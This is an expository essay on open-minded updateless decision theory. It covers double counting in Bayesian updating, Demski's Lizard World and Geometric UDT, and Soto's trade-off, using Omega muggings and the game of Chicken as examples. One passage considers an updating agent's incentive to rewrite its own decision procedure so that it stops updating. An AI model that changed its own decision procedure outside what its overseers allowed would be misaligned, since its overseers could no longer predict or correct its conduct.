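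The worry is double counting. The data suggested the hypothesis and perhaps influenced its prior, and the agent then counts them again in its favour. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, give an example that shows how much the second count can matter. Suppose a biased coin lands heads nine times in ten, and ten tosses produce nine heads and a tail. The true hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of about 0.039. Someone now proposes that the sequence was bound to come out precisely as it did. If the agent gives this hypothesis a prior of only 1/200 and previously relied on the true one, conditioning on the ten tosses raises it to

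(0.005 × 1) / (0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.039) ≈ 0.11.

An updateless agent would rank its policies using a prior of 1/200 for the new hypothesis, because it doesn't count the tosses in the hypothesis's favour. If the perfect fit leads it to set the prior at 1/10 instead, it has counted the tosses once. An open-minded updater that made the same mistake would count them twice, first in setting the prior and again in updating, and would end up with a probability of about 0.74.

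Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that double counting can do lasting harm. If an ordinary Bayesian's fixed list of hypotheses includes the true one, its predictions of the next outcome will converge on the correct ones with probability 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn's agents lose this guarantee, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, if false hypotheses keep arriving forever.

Limiting the size of the reserve doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin is fair, and the catch-all has a quarter of the prior left. Hypotheses added later receive a half, a quarter and an eighth of that reserve, and so on, so the third starts with 1/32 of the prior. If the existing hypotheses all give each outcome a probability of one half, their weights fall by a factor of 128 over seven tosses, while a third new hypothesis designed to fit all seven keeps its full weight. It then gets about 80% of the agent's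 confidence, and if it makes a strongly biased prediction about the next toss, so does the agent. Later hypotheses have smaller priors, but they can have the same effect after a few more tosses.

The repair is to stop old data from counting for or against a new hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide's "forward-looking" agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. A hypothesis given a prior of 1/200 then starts with a credence of 1/200, and only later data can raise it. Together with a limited reserve, this restores convergence for predictions of the next outcome.

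Alice plays one game, so long-run convergence doesn't matter for her. The forward-looking agent isn't a model of updatelessness, because it updates its old hypotheses in the usual way and conditions on everything it learns later. The repair does show how to stop the data that suggested a hypothesis from confirming it a second time. But those data can still influence the hypothesis's prior, because the agent chooses that prior after seeing them.

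The limited reserve can at least cap the evidence's influence. If Alice had set aside a probability of 0.08 before the game for kinds of opponent she hadn't thought of, and treated this as a limit, she could never assign crazy opponents more than 0.08. She would then dare however much her opponent's dare impressed her. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that such a limit works only if the reserve is a definite number, whereas Wenmackers and Romeijn had allowed it to be indefinite or infinitesimally close to 1.

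This protection would make Alice closed-minded about the extent of her own ignorance. If she now thinks that 0.08 was far too little to set aside, open-minded updatelessness requires her to correct it, because she should use the prior she should have had. Holding to the limit would rule out that correction.

### A prior without a starting date

Some of the difficulty comes from describing the revised prior as one that Alice held in the past. At the start of the game, she had no opinion about crazy opponents, so she can't recover one by remembering. Epistemologists avoid this problem with the ur-prior, which represents an agent's credences before any evidence. One can read it as a description of how the agent weighs evidence, without supposing that she ever held those credences.

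Several philosophers have used ur-priors to replace the usual rule of conditioning step by step. Under their rule, an agent conditions her ur-prior on her total evidence each time, instead of updating yesterday's credences. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, notes that authors interpret this rule differently and that the different interpretations solve different problems. People looked for an alternative to ordinary conditioning partly because of the problem of learning about new theories.

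In the discussion of the open-minded updatelessness proposal, Levinstein recalled that Meacham had put forward a similar theory of choice elsewhere, in which an agent estimates its initial credences and acts on the plan they favour. One of the proposal's authors replied that one could take the ur-prior to be the prior an agent would or should have had with greater awareness, so that it would change when the agent's awareness grew.

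On this reading, it is easy to state what Alice should do. Let U be her ur-prior over her enlarged list, and let K be everything she knew at time 0. Then

P*(H) = U(H given K).

The open-minded updater uses U(H given K and E) instead. Both agents have the same ur-prior, and neither had to have an opinion about crazy opponents when the game began.

This also suggests a way to remove evidence that has already affected Alice's opinions. Suppose she now thinks her opponent is as likely to be crazy as not, and judges that a dare was ten times as probable from a crazy opponent as from a normal one. Dividing her present odds by ten gives odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 0.09, so she dares. If she underestimates the ratio and divides by only five, some of the evidence stays in her prior, which is then about 0.17, and she swerves.

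The method fails when an observation settles the question. If Alice is certain that only a crazy opponent would have dared against her, her credence in "crazy" is now 1. It would be 1 whatever positive prior she had started from, so dividing can't recover that prior. She has to work out a prior from what she knew about drivers before the game.

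## A version that does update, but slowly

The agent that Macé and colleagues describe tries to keep what it has seen out of its revised prior. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) uses the same name for an agent that deliberately lets its observations affect its prior, after a delay. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) Demski's agent can change the probabilities it uses to rank policies without thinking of a new hypothesis. It may have considered every relevant hypothesis from the start and later regret the weight it gave some of them. LessWrong's tag page on open-minded updatelessness, which Demski last edited in May 2026, covers both ideas by describing an approach that allows "some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence".

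Demski therefore can't defend his agent by saying that adding a hypothesis differs from conditioning on an observation. His agent does condition, so the critic is right that it updates. That leaves the question of whether an agent can condition late and still keep the benefits of not updating.

### Lizard World

People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega usually give the agent a prior in which nothing matters except Omega's game. Demski points out that a realistic agent would first have to learn that it was playing such a game. To learn about an unfamiliar world, it would need to start with a broad prior, which spreads probability over a great many possible worlds, including some very strange ones.

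In his example, the agent's prior gives a probability of one half to ending up on Earth and one half to ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is the one an updating agent would follow. (They overlook the fact that seeking their reward is itself a piece of updateless reasoning.) The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega reports that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth R dollars, the two policies were worth

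U(pay) = 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475,

U(refuse) = 0.5 × R.

The agent refuses whenever R is more than $4,950, although it can see that it is not in Lizard World. Making the lizards improbable doesn't remove the problem if the prior also includes very large rewards. If Lizard World has a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of about $5 billion is enough to make the agent refuse.

The lizards reward refusers just as No-mega does, and the arithmetic is the same. Yet refusing because No-mega might have been in the box seemed reasonable, while refusing because of the lizards seems mad. The difference is that the agent with the box had judged that No-mega deserved its probability, but nobody would defend giving Lizard World a probability of one half. Demski thinks a reason found in the prior is not always a good reason.

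An updating agent may also start with foolish hypotheses, but it drops the ones its observations contradict, which an updateless agent never does. The effects of strange worlds might partly cancel out if some lizards reward payers and others reward refusers, but they need not balance in every decision.

### Eventual Learning

Demski considers a condition that would eventually free the agent from the lizards. Let Pₜ be the result of conditioning the original prior, P₀, on everything observed up to time t. An agent satisfies Eventual Learning if, at each time t, it follows the policy that is best under P at time f(t), where f never decreases and grows without bound. The agent has then conditioned on its history up to time f(t), and it treats everything more recent updatelessly.

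Demski illustrates a lack of learning with a version of the game in which Omega comes back every week. Omega tossed its coin once, before the first visit, and it landed tails. Omega asks for $100 each week, forever. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. An ordinary updateless agent pays every week, because under P₀ each payment is worth $4,950, as in the single game. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

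Suppose instead that f(t) = ⌊t/10⌋, or t divided by 10 and rounded down, and that the agent sees the coin in week 1. In weeks 1 to 9, f(t) is 0, so the agent ranks its policies by P₀. Heads still has a probability of one half under P₀, so the agent pays. In week 10, f(t) becomes 1 and the agent switches to P₁, under which heads has a probability of 0 and paying is worth −$100, so it refuses from then on.

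The delay determines how much of the original benefit the agent collects. Demski assumes later money counts for less, so that the endless series has a definite value. The results below assume each week counts for 0.1% less than the week before.

| f(t) | Weeks in which the agent pays | Share of the value, under P₀, of always paying |
|---|---|---|
| t | None | 0% |
| ⌊t/10⌋ | 1 to 9 | 0.9% |
| ⌊t/1000⌋ | 1 to 999 | 63% |
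| 0 at all times (breaks Eventual Learning) | All | 100% |

In the first row, f(t) = t, so the agent always conditions on everything it has observed, which is ordinary full updating. The other two permitted agents also stop paying, but later. More generally, if f grows without bound and the agent observes something at time n, then f(t) eventually reaches n, and from then on the agent acts as if it had conditioned on that observation.

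The agent still never finishes updating. With f(t) = ⌊t/10⌋, there are always nine tenths of its history that it hasn't conditioned on. Suppose Omega tosses a new coin every week and makes a separate offer about each. The agent has conditioned only on old tosses, never on this week's, so it pays every time the coin lands tails, whereas a full updater never pays. Demski wants a slow learning rate so that an agent can learn from experience that it faces such offers and still accept them.

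### What the delay protects

Unlike the agent that thinks of No-mega and refuses, the agent that stops paying in week 10 still thinks its original plan was right. It refuses as an ordinary updater would, but nine weeks later.

The delay still gives it some protection against exploitation. Suppose a blackmailer makes a threat only if he foresees that it will work. He won't threaten an updateless agent that plans never to give in. An agent with f(t) = ⌊t/10⌋ refuses at first, but may give in once it has conditioned on the fact that he made the threat. He has to keep a threat made in week 1 open until week 10, and one made in week 50 open until week 500. Many threats can't last that long, and in a single game of Chicken the cars meet well before the agent has conditioned on the dare. But a patient blackmailer can get from this agent what he could get from an updater.

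Demski imagines a critic of his view who objects that an agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. Given the choice at the outset, it would commit itself to keep paying. Demski replies that he knows of no proof that updateless agents would keep their own decision procedure either. He suspects that an agent with a broad and foolish prior would change itself out of ignorance. His reply weakens the comparison between the two kinds of agent, but an updating agent with a sensible prior, such as one that is right about Omega's coin, still has an incentive to stop updating.

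### Restricting the prior instead

Demski's other condition, Learning-UDT, keeps the agent updateless and limits the priors it may have. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best under Pₙ. Since this includes P₀, the agent's decisions must eventually be best under its original prior as well as under each set of beliefs it would have reached by conditioning. This is possible only if the same acts come to be best under all of them.

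Suppose Omega makes only a hundred weekly offers. Until week 100, P₀ recommends paying and P₁ recommends refusing. After that the coin no longer matters, so an agent that paid every week can satisfy both. If the offers never end, P₀ and P₁ always disagree and no agent can satisfy both. Demski says in a footnote that a full updater would satisfy Learning-UDT, but by his definition this is true only where the old and new beliefs eventually agree. If the offers never end, a full updater violates P₀'s recommendation every week.

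Learning-UDT therefore rules out priors in which one branch depends endlessly on what the agent does in another. An agent that satisfied it would still differ from an ordinary updater, because it would never abandon P₀. The interlocutor objects that unless someone can explain why reality contains no such endless dependence, the advice is to be deluded. Demski concedes for now that endless muggings and Lizard Worlds are possible.

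Demski offers two partial defences of this limit on dependence between branches. First, theorists who study learning often assume that the world contains no traps, meaning mistakes that an agent can never undo, because no agent could safely explore a world that might be full of them. They don't believe this is true of the real world, and the limit could be an assumption of the same kind. Second, an agent with finite computing power can believe in only so many connections between branches at once, so it might satisfy the limit without trying to. Demski considers it an open problem whether any prior is broad enough for learning and still meets the condition.

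Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, wrote in a December 2025 comment on Demski's essay that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning eventually requires something like conditioning. She proposes relying on the prior for physical facts and learning about logical ones, meaning facts that one could settle by calculation. Demski has a version of the endless mugging in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and he expects it to trouble people who would happily pay forever over a coin. Under Kosoy's proposal, an agent would presumably keep paying over the coin but eventually stop paying over the digit. Eventual Learning doesn't distinguish between the two cases, since it depends only on how long ago the agent learned something. Kosoy believes that her own criterion for learning implies something like Eventual Learning, but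 she leaves the proof to future work.

### Could the old prior do the work?

The interlocutor also doubts that an agent ever needs to replace its prior. He says the prior is, from the agent's point of view, the most accurate description of the world it can give. He cites work by Levinstein on agents that rate possible beliefs by how good they expect the resulting decisions to be. Such agents tend to rate their own beliefs highest.

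Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. You can expect tomorrow's official weather forecast to be better than your own guess without knowing what the forecast will be. The interlocutor replies that an ordinary prior already allows for this, through what philosophers call the reflection principle. If P is your prior and B is the better set of beliefs, then

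P(X given that B assigns X the probability y) = y.

You treat the forecast as one more observation. If it gives rain 80%, so do you, and you have not needed a new prior.

For the weather, this works even if you are updateless. If your policy is to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 30%, you will act just as an updater would. As with Dai's urn, what happens in one branch doesn't depend on what you do in another.

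A prior that trusts better beliefs doesn't stop the agent from serving the lizards unless the agent also conditions on those beliefs. Suppose the agent fully trusts an expert who knows which world it is in. Before the expert speaks, the agent assigns Lizard World a probability of one half. The expert then says "Earth". By the reflection principle, the agent's probability for Lizard World given this statement is 0. But an updateless agent doesn't rank its policies by that probability, so it keeps refusing Omega.

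Demski's first answer to the interlocutor is that B may be too large to treat as a possible observation. The agent would have to assign probabilities to all the forms B might take, so its prior would have to contain them. That may be impossible if B is as large and detailed as the prior itself. The interlocutor takes this to mean that changing priors is a shortcut for agents with limited computing power, and that the perfect agent would still be updateless. Demski thinks this gives too much weight to the ideal agent.

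His second answer is that we are uncertain which prior is correct. He imagines that designers are building a superintelligent machine and know exactly what humans value, so they only have to choose its prior. The interlocutor would give it the human prior. But the designers can't specify that prior exactly and have only narrowed it to two candidates. The machine will be able to find out which is right. If it stays updateless and gives each candidate a probability of one half, the wrong one may lead it to do something catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The interlocutor agrees that the machine should learn which candidate is right. Demski then says that we are in the machine's position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

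This is a better reason for changing a prior than the mere age of an observation, but it supports less updating than Eventual Learning requires. When people say that Omega's coin is fair, Demski thinks they assume something about which probabilities are correct. Roughly, the coin belongs to a long run of tosses, about half of them heads, with no pattern that the agent could exploit. Suppose that after time 0 the agent finds a record of a thousand earlier tosses, only five of them heads. It may conclude that the correct prior for heads was 0.005. Paying was then worth

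0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50,

and the agent should refuse, even if it ignores how this toss landed. Demski's argument about the correct prior gives it a reason to use the record. Macé and colleagues would exclude the record, because the agent didn't have it at time 0. Neither argument gives the agent a reason to condition on this particular toss of a coin it still believes to be fair, and an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning will eventually do that too.

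### Geometric UDT

Demski's 2024 essay also suggests treating the choice of policy as a negotiation between branches. Suppose Omega will make five offers on one coin, and the agent starts with $500 in either branch. Each acceptance takes $100 from the tails branch and adds $10,000 to the heads branch. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, rather than the average. Accepting twice gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million, while accepting three times gives $30,500 × $200, or 6.1 million. Accepting all five leaves nothing in the tails branch, so the product is 0. The agent therefore accepts twice, whereas an updater would never accept and an ordinary updateless agent would accept every time.

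In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), Demski turned this idea into a definite procedure, based on the Nash bargaining solution. In Nash's theory, negotiators compare each possible agreement with what they would get if the talks failed, and choose the agreement for which the product of their gains is largest. One can picture a delegate for each hypothesis, who cares only about how well the agent does if that hypothesis is true. The procedure has four steps:

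1. Divide the prior into hypotheses.
2. Work out the policy that an updating agent would follow. This is the fallback if the delegates don't agree.
3. For every other policy, calculate each delegate's gain, which is the policy's expected utility if the hypothesis is true minus the fallback's.
4. Choose the policy with the largest product of gains.

Demski's example again concerns a superintelligent machine, whose designers this time don't know whether human values come down to rainbows or puppies. They give each hypothesis a probability of one half, and the machine will learn the truth within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are right, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are right. If each hypothesis counts only what happens in the world where it is true, an updateless machine will make whichever turns out to be right, as the designers hope,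 because that policy is worth (100 + 90)/2 = 95, more than any other.

This becomes a problem if the hypotheses are what Demski calls "nosy neighbors". On the nosy rainbow hypothesis, rainbows matter equally in the actual world and in the world that would have existed if puppies had been right. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if rainbows are right and 0 otherwise, an average of 100. Making whatever turns out to be right still averages 95, so the updateless machine makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

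Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to make whatever turns out to be right, which gives the rainbow delegate 100 and the puppy delegate 90. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy delegate with nothing, so it is not an acceptable agreement. With these numbers no policy makes both delegates better off, and the fallback stands. (It ties with the perverse policy of making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, because nosy delegates don't mind where they get what they want.)

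The delegates would have something to trade if we changed the numbers slightly. Suppose rainbows are easier to make in the puppy world, so filling it with rainbows is worth 200 instead of 100.

| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make whatever is right (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | 200 × (−90) = −18,000 |
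| Fill the rainbow world with puppies, and the puppy world with three parts rainbows to one part puppies | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 | 50 × 22.5 = 1,125 |

An updater follows the first policy, an ordinary updateless agent follows the second, and Geometric UDT follows the third. The rainbow delegate has given up the world where rainbows are harder to make in exchange for most of the world where they are easier to make.

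Geometric UDT uses updating to set the minimum that each hypothesis must receive. It then chooses a whole policy by bargaining, before any observation, and keeps to it. In the example, the machine may learn for certain that humans value rainbows and still fill their universe with puppies, which no updater would do. Demski notes that the chosen policy always maximises expected utility under some prior, though not usually under the agent's honest one. Here that "fair prior" gives the rainbow hypothesis about 0.31 instead of 0.5 because of the terms of the bargain, not because of any evidence.

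Someone who trusts the honest prior may see no reason to bargain. In the comments under *Geometric UDT*, one reader argued that if both hypotheses are nosy, always making rainbows is right, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds fully express what we care about. If they instead express uncertainty about values we really have, he wants a policy that is better by our true values, whichever those turn out to be. Geometric UDT can meet this standard when compared with updating, but not when compared with always making rainbows, because if rainbows are right, always making them would have done better.

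The procedure also has technical problems. Demski points out that if two delegates have exactly opposite preferences, any gain for one is a loss for the other. At best, both gain nothing, so the product of the gains is 0 and the agent becomes indifferent to improvements that every other delegate would welcome. Another reader noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula could select a policy that is worse for both delegates. Allowing only policies that leave no delegate below the fallback would fix this.

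With that repair, Geometric UDT handles some lizard cases but not others. If the lizards reward people for burning their money on Earth, an ordinary updateless agent may burn it, but the Earth delegate would refuse, because an updater on Earth keeps its money. If the lizards reward updating itself, as in Demski's story, the fallback already gives their delegate the best outcome it could get. Paying Omega would make that delegate worse off, and no other deal could benefit it, so the agent refuses to pay.

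The result also depends heavily on how the first step divides the prior into hypotheses. If Omega's game with a fair coin counts as one hypothesis, its delegate gains $4,950 on average from paying, so the agent pays. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, the tails delegate loses $100 and blocks the deal, so the agent keeps its money, as an updater would. If the whole prior is one hypothesis, there is only one delegate and no bargaining, so Geometric UDT is the same as ordinary updateless decision theory.

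## Whether the distinction is ad hoc

An agent using Demski's bargaining procedure can accept or refuse the same offer, depending on how someone has divided its prior. Macé and colleagues' proposal also relies on a division, between the observations an agent sets aside and the new hypotheses it takes into account. A critic can accept that this division makes the agent act differently from an updater and still object that it is ad hoc.

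A distinction is ad hoc if nothing supports it except the verdicts it gives. An example is the rule that agents should ignore coins but learn from drivers. Under this rule, an agent would pay Omega and Alice could swerve for a crazy opponent, but nobody would propose it unless they already wanted those answers. A distinction is also ad hoc if nobody can apply it until they know the verdict. If Alice's friends called the dare a "discovery" whenever swerving seemed wise and an "observation" whenever it seemed weak, they would only be expressing their opinion of swerving.

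A defender must therefore justify the distinction without mentioning Omega or Alice, and have a way to sort new information before working out what the agent will do with it.

### What a plan can provide for

An agent that knows about Omega's game before the toss can decide in advance what to do on tails. If the coin lands tails, the agent has learned only what its plan already allowed for, so it has no reason to reconsider.

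The agent with the box, by contrast, had never considered No-mega when comparing policies, so its plan to pay didn't reflect a judgement that No-mega was too unlikely to matter. It also couldn't have planned for No-mega in particular because, as Pettigrew pointed out in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, an agent that considers a particular hypothesis is already aware of it.

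This reason for the distinction applies whether the agent pays or refuses. We can also use it in advance by listing what the agent had conceived of when it made its plan.

But a plan can cover surprises in general terms. The agent could add a clause such as "if I think of something new, carry on as before". Closed-mindedness would then be part of the plan, and there would be no cases left for open-mindedness to handle. How useful such a clause is depends on what an agent can believe about things it hasn't conceived of.

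It can believe a fair amount about how often they will turn up. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Burkhard Schipper works out what a person's choices must be like for her beliefs about novelty to follow a simple rule. Suppose she has sampled T objects of k different kinds, and that kind j has turned up nⱼ times. Then

P(the next object is of a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ),

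P(the next object is of kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ).

A higher θ means she expected more novelty to begin with, and a higher α means the new kinds she has already met make her expect more new kinds.

Suppose Alice has met nineteen drivers, all normal. If θ is 1 and α is 0, which gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, she assigns a probability of 1/20 to the next driver being of a new kind. If instead the nineteen drivers were of three kinds and α is 0.5, with θ still 1, she assigns (1.5 + 1)/20, or 1/8. She can therefore plan for a new kind of driver and say how likely one is, but she has no idea what that driver will do.

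Karni and Vierø at first left beliefs about becoming aware out of their work on reverse Bayesianism. According to Schipper, they later extended their theory to an agent that believes it may discover a new outcome, while his own model covers new objects. To use such a belief in a plan, the agent has to assign a value to an outcome it can't describe, as Alice did when she guessed that daring against an unknown kind of opponent would lose 4 points. Her guess can make her more cautious in general, but she can't use it to work out which discoveries call for caution.

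Different discoveries call for different responses. If Alice discovers that 20% of opponents are crazy and the rest normal, she does better to swerve. If she discovers instead that 20% are bullies, who ram anyone who would swerve, she does better to dare, because swerving is worth −2.8 and always daring is worth 0. A clause that required the same action after every discovery would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

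She could write a better clause: "If I think of a new kind of opponent, I will work out how probable it should have seemed at the outset, and follow whichever policy was best." This is open-minded updatelessness. An agent with this clause in its plan is still following the plan when it re-ranks its policies after a discovery.

The agent has a reason not to write a similar clause for observations, such as "when the coin lands, I will condition on the result and do what then looks best." It can calculate in advance that this clause is worth $0, while a plan to pay is worth $4,950. It can't do the same calculation for discoveries, because it would need a list of them with the best response to each.

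A clause can still sort discoveries by their source. Alice can't describe crazy opponents before she has thought of them, but she can describe "ideas that came to me because of something my opponent did". She could plan to accept every new idea except those. She would then dare in Chicken no matter how common she thought crazy opponents were, as she would under the guarded version of the proposal. So the limits of planning give an agent a reason to let discoveries in general change its ranking, but not necessarily every discovery.

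### Deferring to a more aware self

The authors gave another reason in their reply to Dagon. An agent making a commitment can recognise that its awareness is limited and defer to a version of itself that is aware of more considerations. They found this deference attractive.

The agent's later self usually has more evidence as well as more awareness. If the agent should defer to its later self because that self is aware of more, then it seems the agent should also defer because that self knows more, and an agent that always defers to its better-informed self is simply updating.

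A better-informed self may no longer want what is best overall. Suppose the agent in Omega's game could consult two later selves, one that has conditioned on heads and one that has conditioned on tails. The tails self would advise refusing, which saves $100. The heads self would wish the agent were the sort that pays, which would bring in $10,000. Both know more than the agent did before the toss, but each counts only what happens in its own branch. If the agent lets each self decide for its own branch, it refuses on tails and so gets nothing on heads.

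Now suppose neither self conditions on the toss, but both think of No-mega and judge that it should have had a probability of 0.5. Both conclude that refusing was the better policy. They agree because the new hypothesis affects the value of whole policies, wherever the coin landed. An agent that cares about every branch can therefore accept their judgment about No-mega and still distrust the tails self's judgment about tails.

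Evidence about how common crazy opponents are is hard to classify under this distinction. Suppose Alice has always known about crazy opponents. At time 0, she thinks it equally likely that her town is calm, with 2% of drivers crazy, or wild, with 12%. Later she reads a reliable traffic survey and learns that the town is wild. This changes how she should rank her policies, whatever her opponent does next, so reading the survey resembles learning of a new hypothesis. But she also learns which of two possible towns she is in, much as the agent learns which branch it is in by seeing tails.

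Alice doesn't have to decide which it resembles more, because she could have planned for the survey. Under her prior,

U(always dare) = 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.7,

U(dare if the survey says "calm", swerve if it says "wild") = 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6.

In the calm town, Alice swerves for nobody and crashes into the 2% who are crazy. Following the survey is the better policy, so an updateless Alice follows it without conditioning on the result.

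If normal opponents could forge the survey, they would always show her the alarming version. In the calm town, 98% of drivers would then frighten her into swerving, and she would still crash into the other 2%, for an average of −1.18. In the wild town she would get −1. Following the survey would average about −1.09 overall, so she would do better to ignore it and always dare. She can already work out from her prior which policy to adopt in each case, provided she has considered whether anyone can tamper with the survey.

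So evidence doesn't belong in the prior just because it bears on every branch of the game. The record of a thousand lopsided coin tosses, which Macé and colleagues' definition keeps out of the prior, works the same way. If the agent initially gave some credence to the coin being biased, its best policy may be to refuse Omega after finding such a record.

Suppose, finally, that Alice had never thought of crazy opponents until she read the survey, so she gets the idea and the 12% figure together. An open-minded updateless Alice adds the idea to her prior but sets the figure aside, asking how likely calm and wild towns should have seemed at the outset. She then looks for the best policy under that prior. That policy may well be to swerve if a reliable survey reports 12%, in which case she can still act on the figure.

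### A claim that arrives with its proof

It is harder to separate an idea from the evidence for it in mathematics. In their exchange with Kokotajlo, the authors' side described an agent that plays Omega's game with a mathematical statement, P, in place of the coin. The agent becomes aware of P and learns a proof of it at the same moment. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because P is true, and would have given $10,000 to an agent that pays if P had been false. If r is the credence the agent should have had in P at the outset, paying is the better policy when

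(1 − r) × $10,000 > r × $100,

or when r is below about 0.99.

An ideal reasoner sees every consequence of the axioms at once, so it would have been certain of P from the start. Then r would be 1 and the agent should refuse. A reasoner with limited time, who understood P but hadn't found the proof, might reasonably have given P a credence of one half, and then the agent should pay. The definition requires the agent to use the credence it should have had, but doesn't specify which of these reasoners sets the standard.

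Defenders of open-minded updatelessness agreed that nobody knows how to assign such priors, but said that every decision theory that relies on them has this problem. Macé and colleagues had already listed it among the issues they didn't address, along with whether to update on logical evidence at all. The defenders are right that an ordinary updateless agent faces the same problem with a digit of π. But someone who thought about a digit before calculating it may remember how confident they were, while the agent that has just heard of P has no earlier opinion to remember.

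The easier a statement is to prove, the harder it is to separate becoming aware of it from learning that it is true. Mathematicians understood Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before anyone proved it, so one can ask how confident a sensible person should have been without the proof. The two are nearly impossible to separate for the statement that two odd numbers add up to an even one, because most people who understand it can see almost immediately why it is true.

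### A better way to set priors

In the other awkward case, the agent discovers better principles rather than a new hypothesis about the world. Macé and colleagues point out that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary or based on principles the agent would reject on reflection. They think it plausible that such an agent should be able to revisit its commitments when it makes this kind of discovery.

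Suppose Alice knows about normal and crazy opponents, divides her credence equally between them, and plans to swerve. Then an argument persuades her to estimate how often each kind of opponent arises. She lowers her prior for crazy opponents to 0.05 and plans to dare.

If this counts as a legitimate revision, the distinction is really between finding out which branch one is in and correcting one's view of what the prior should have been, not between observations and new hypotheses. Deference supports drawing it there, because the argument gives Alice the same reason to re-rank her policies in every branch. The limits of planning support it only if the principle was new to her. If she already knew both principles and only changed her mind about which was better, she could have planned for that.

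Observations can also support a principle. Suppose Alice gives up the principle of indifference because she has learned, since time 0, that evolutionary models predict animal fights remarkably well. She is supposed to set her revised prior by her present standards while using only the information she had at time 0. She can't do both, because her present standard rests on what she learned later. If she keeps the standard, her prior is influenced by that evidence.

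Macé and colleagues also ask whether an agent should be open-minded about its values, and leave the question for later work. Deference seems less attractive when values change. A change in Alice's values would affect her ranking in every branch too, but she would probably not want to defer to her later self if an opponent had persuaded that self to enjoy losing.

### Observation and pure thought

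Kokotajlo doubted that evidence from observation is distinct from evidence from reasoning. This matters because, as he understood the proposal, the agent has to remove evidence from observation from its prior and keep evidence from reasoning. He also thought the race to commit would return even if the two were distinct. Real agents don't see all the consequences of their beliefs, so they have to build up their hypotheses and priors gradually by thinking. If thinking can reveal that a rival is likely to stand firm, an agent may want to commit before it thinks further.

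Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, discussed the same boundary with readers of a post he published in 2024. One reader thought the natural boundary was for an agent to update on what it computed but not on what it observed. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would refuse to pay in muggings about digits of π, a loss the reader was willing to accept.

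Soto replied that philosophers have long questioned any sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths of experience, and that W. V. Quine argued against one. He allowed that this might not matter in practice, but he doubted that every other agent would give up the chance to gain from what its rivals learn by reasoning. The reader still thought the boundary itself was sharp. A designer can give an agent a prior and a channel for its observations, and whatever the agent calculates internally is then a computation.

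That rule is clear enough to apply in advance, but it doesn't make the distinction that open-minded updatelessness needs. Alice receives the dare through her observation channel. She then works out by her own thinking that crazy opponents are possible, and she may work out in the same way that this opponent is probably one of them. She needs a further rule to accept the first conclusion while setting aside the second.

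Kokotajlo's doubt is most serious when an agent must decide what it could have known by thinking alone. It hardly affects Omega's original game, because nobody could have worked out by thinking alone that a fair coin would land tails.

### Soto's trade-off

In the same post, Soto asks whether superintelligent AI systems could rely on updatelessness to avoid conflict, and he is pessimistic. He describes a range of agents, from one that never revises its prior to one that always updates. Those in between update on only some kinds of information. Soto argues that the same trade-off applies to each piece of information. If the agent lets its actions depend on the information, it can respond better to its situation, but it loses some of the strategic benefit of following a single plan in all situations.

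His example is the trillionth digit of π. An agent that learns whether this digit is odd or even can use the answer wherever it is useful. But if Omega bases a mugging on the digit, an agent that lets the answer affect its choice no longer coordinates with the self that would have found the opposite answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued for this family of decision theories, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then act as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his concern was whether to let an action depend on information, not whether to acquire it. The agent has to decide on that dependence in advance, using a prior that may be badly wrong.

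Soto argues that an agent would lose the strategic benefit if it learned everything first and then decided what to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would just be updateless. In Chicken, for example, Alice can't wait to see whether her opponent dares before deciding whether his dare should influence her, because normal opponents would predict her decision.

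The trade-off would disappear if the agent could foresee exactly when each piece of information would be useful. Soto imagines an agent that will need the digit of π only to answer a question on a television quiz. It can commit to calculating the digit during the quiz and forgetting it afterwards. Real agents can't plan like this because they are unaware of many of the situations they will face. This unawareness is also why the open-minded agent leaves part of its plan open.

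Soto concludes that no general test, valid for every prior, can tell an agent which updates are safe. An agent may notice that certain kinds of realisation are usually harmless, but whether it trusts this pattern depends on its prior, and other agents may have different priors. He thinks open-minded updatelessness leaves this trade-off in place, and he reads it as an exploration of which partial commitments look beneficial given what we now know about how agents interact. He acknowledges that others hoped for more from it.

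In his reply to this passage, Clifton distinguished agents that know of a specific danger in staying open-minded from agents that don't. He called it arbitrary to expect harm without knowing of such a danger, so here the charge of arbitrariness is against closed-mindedness.

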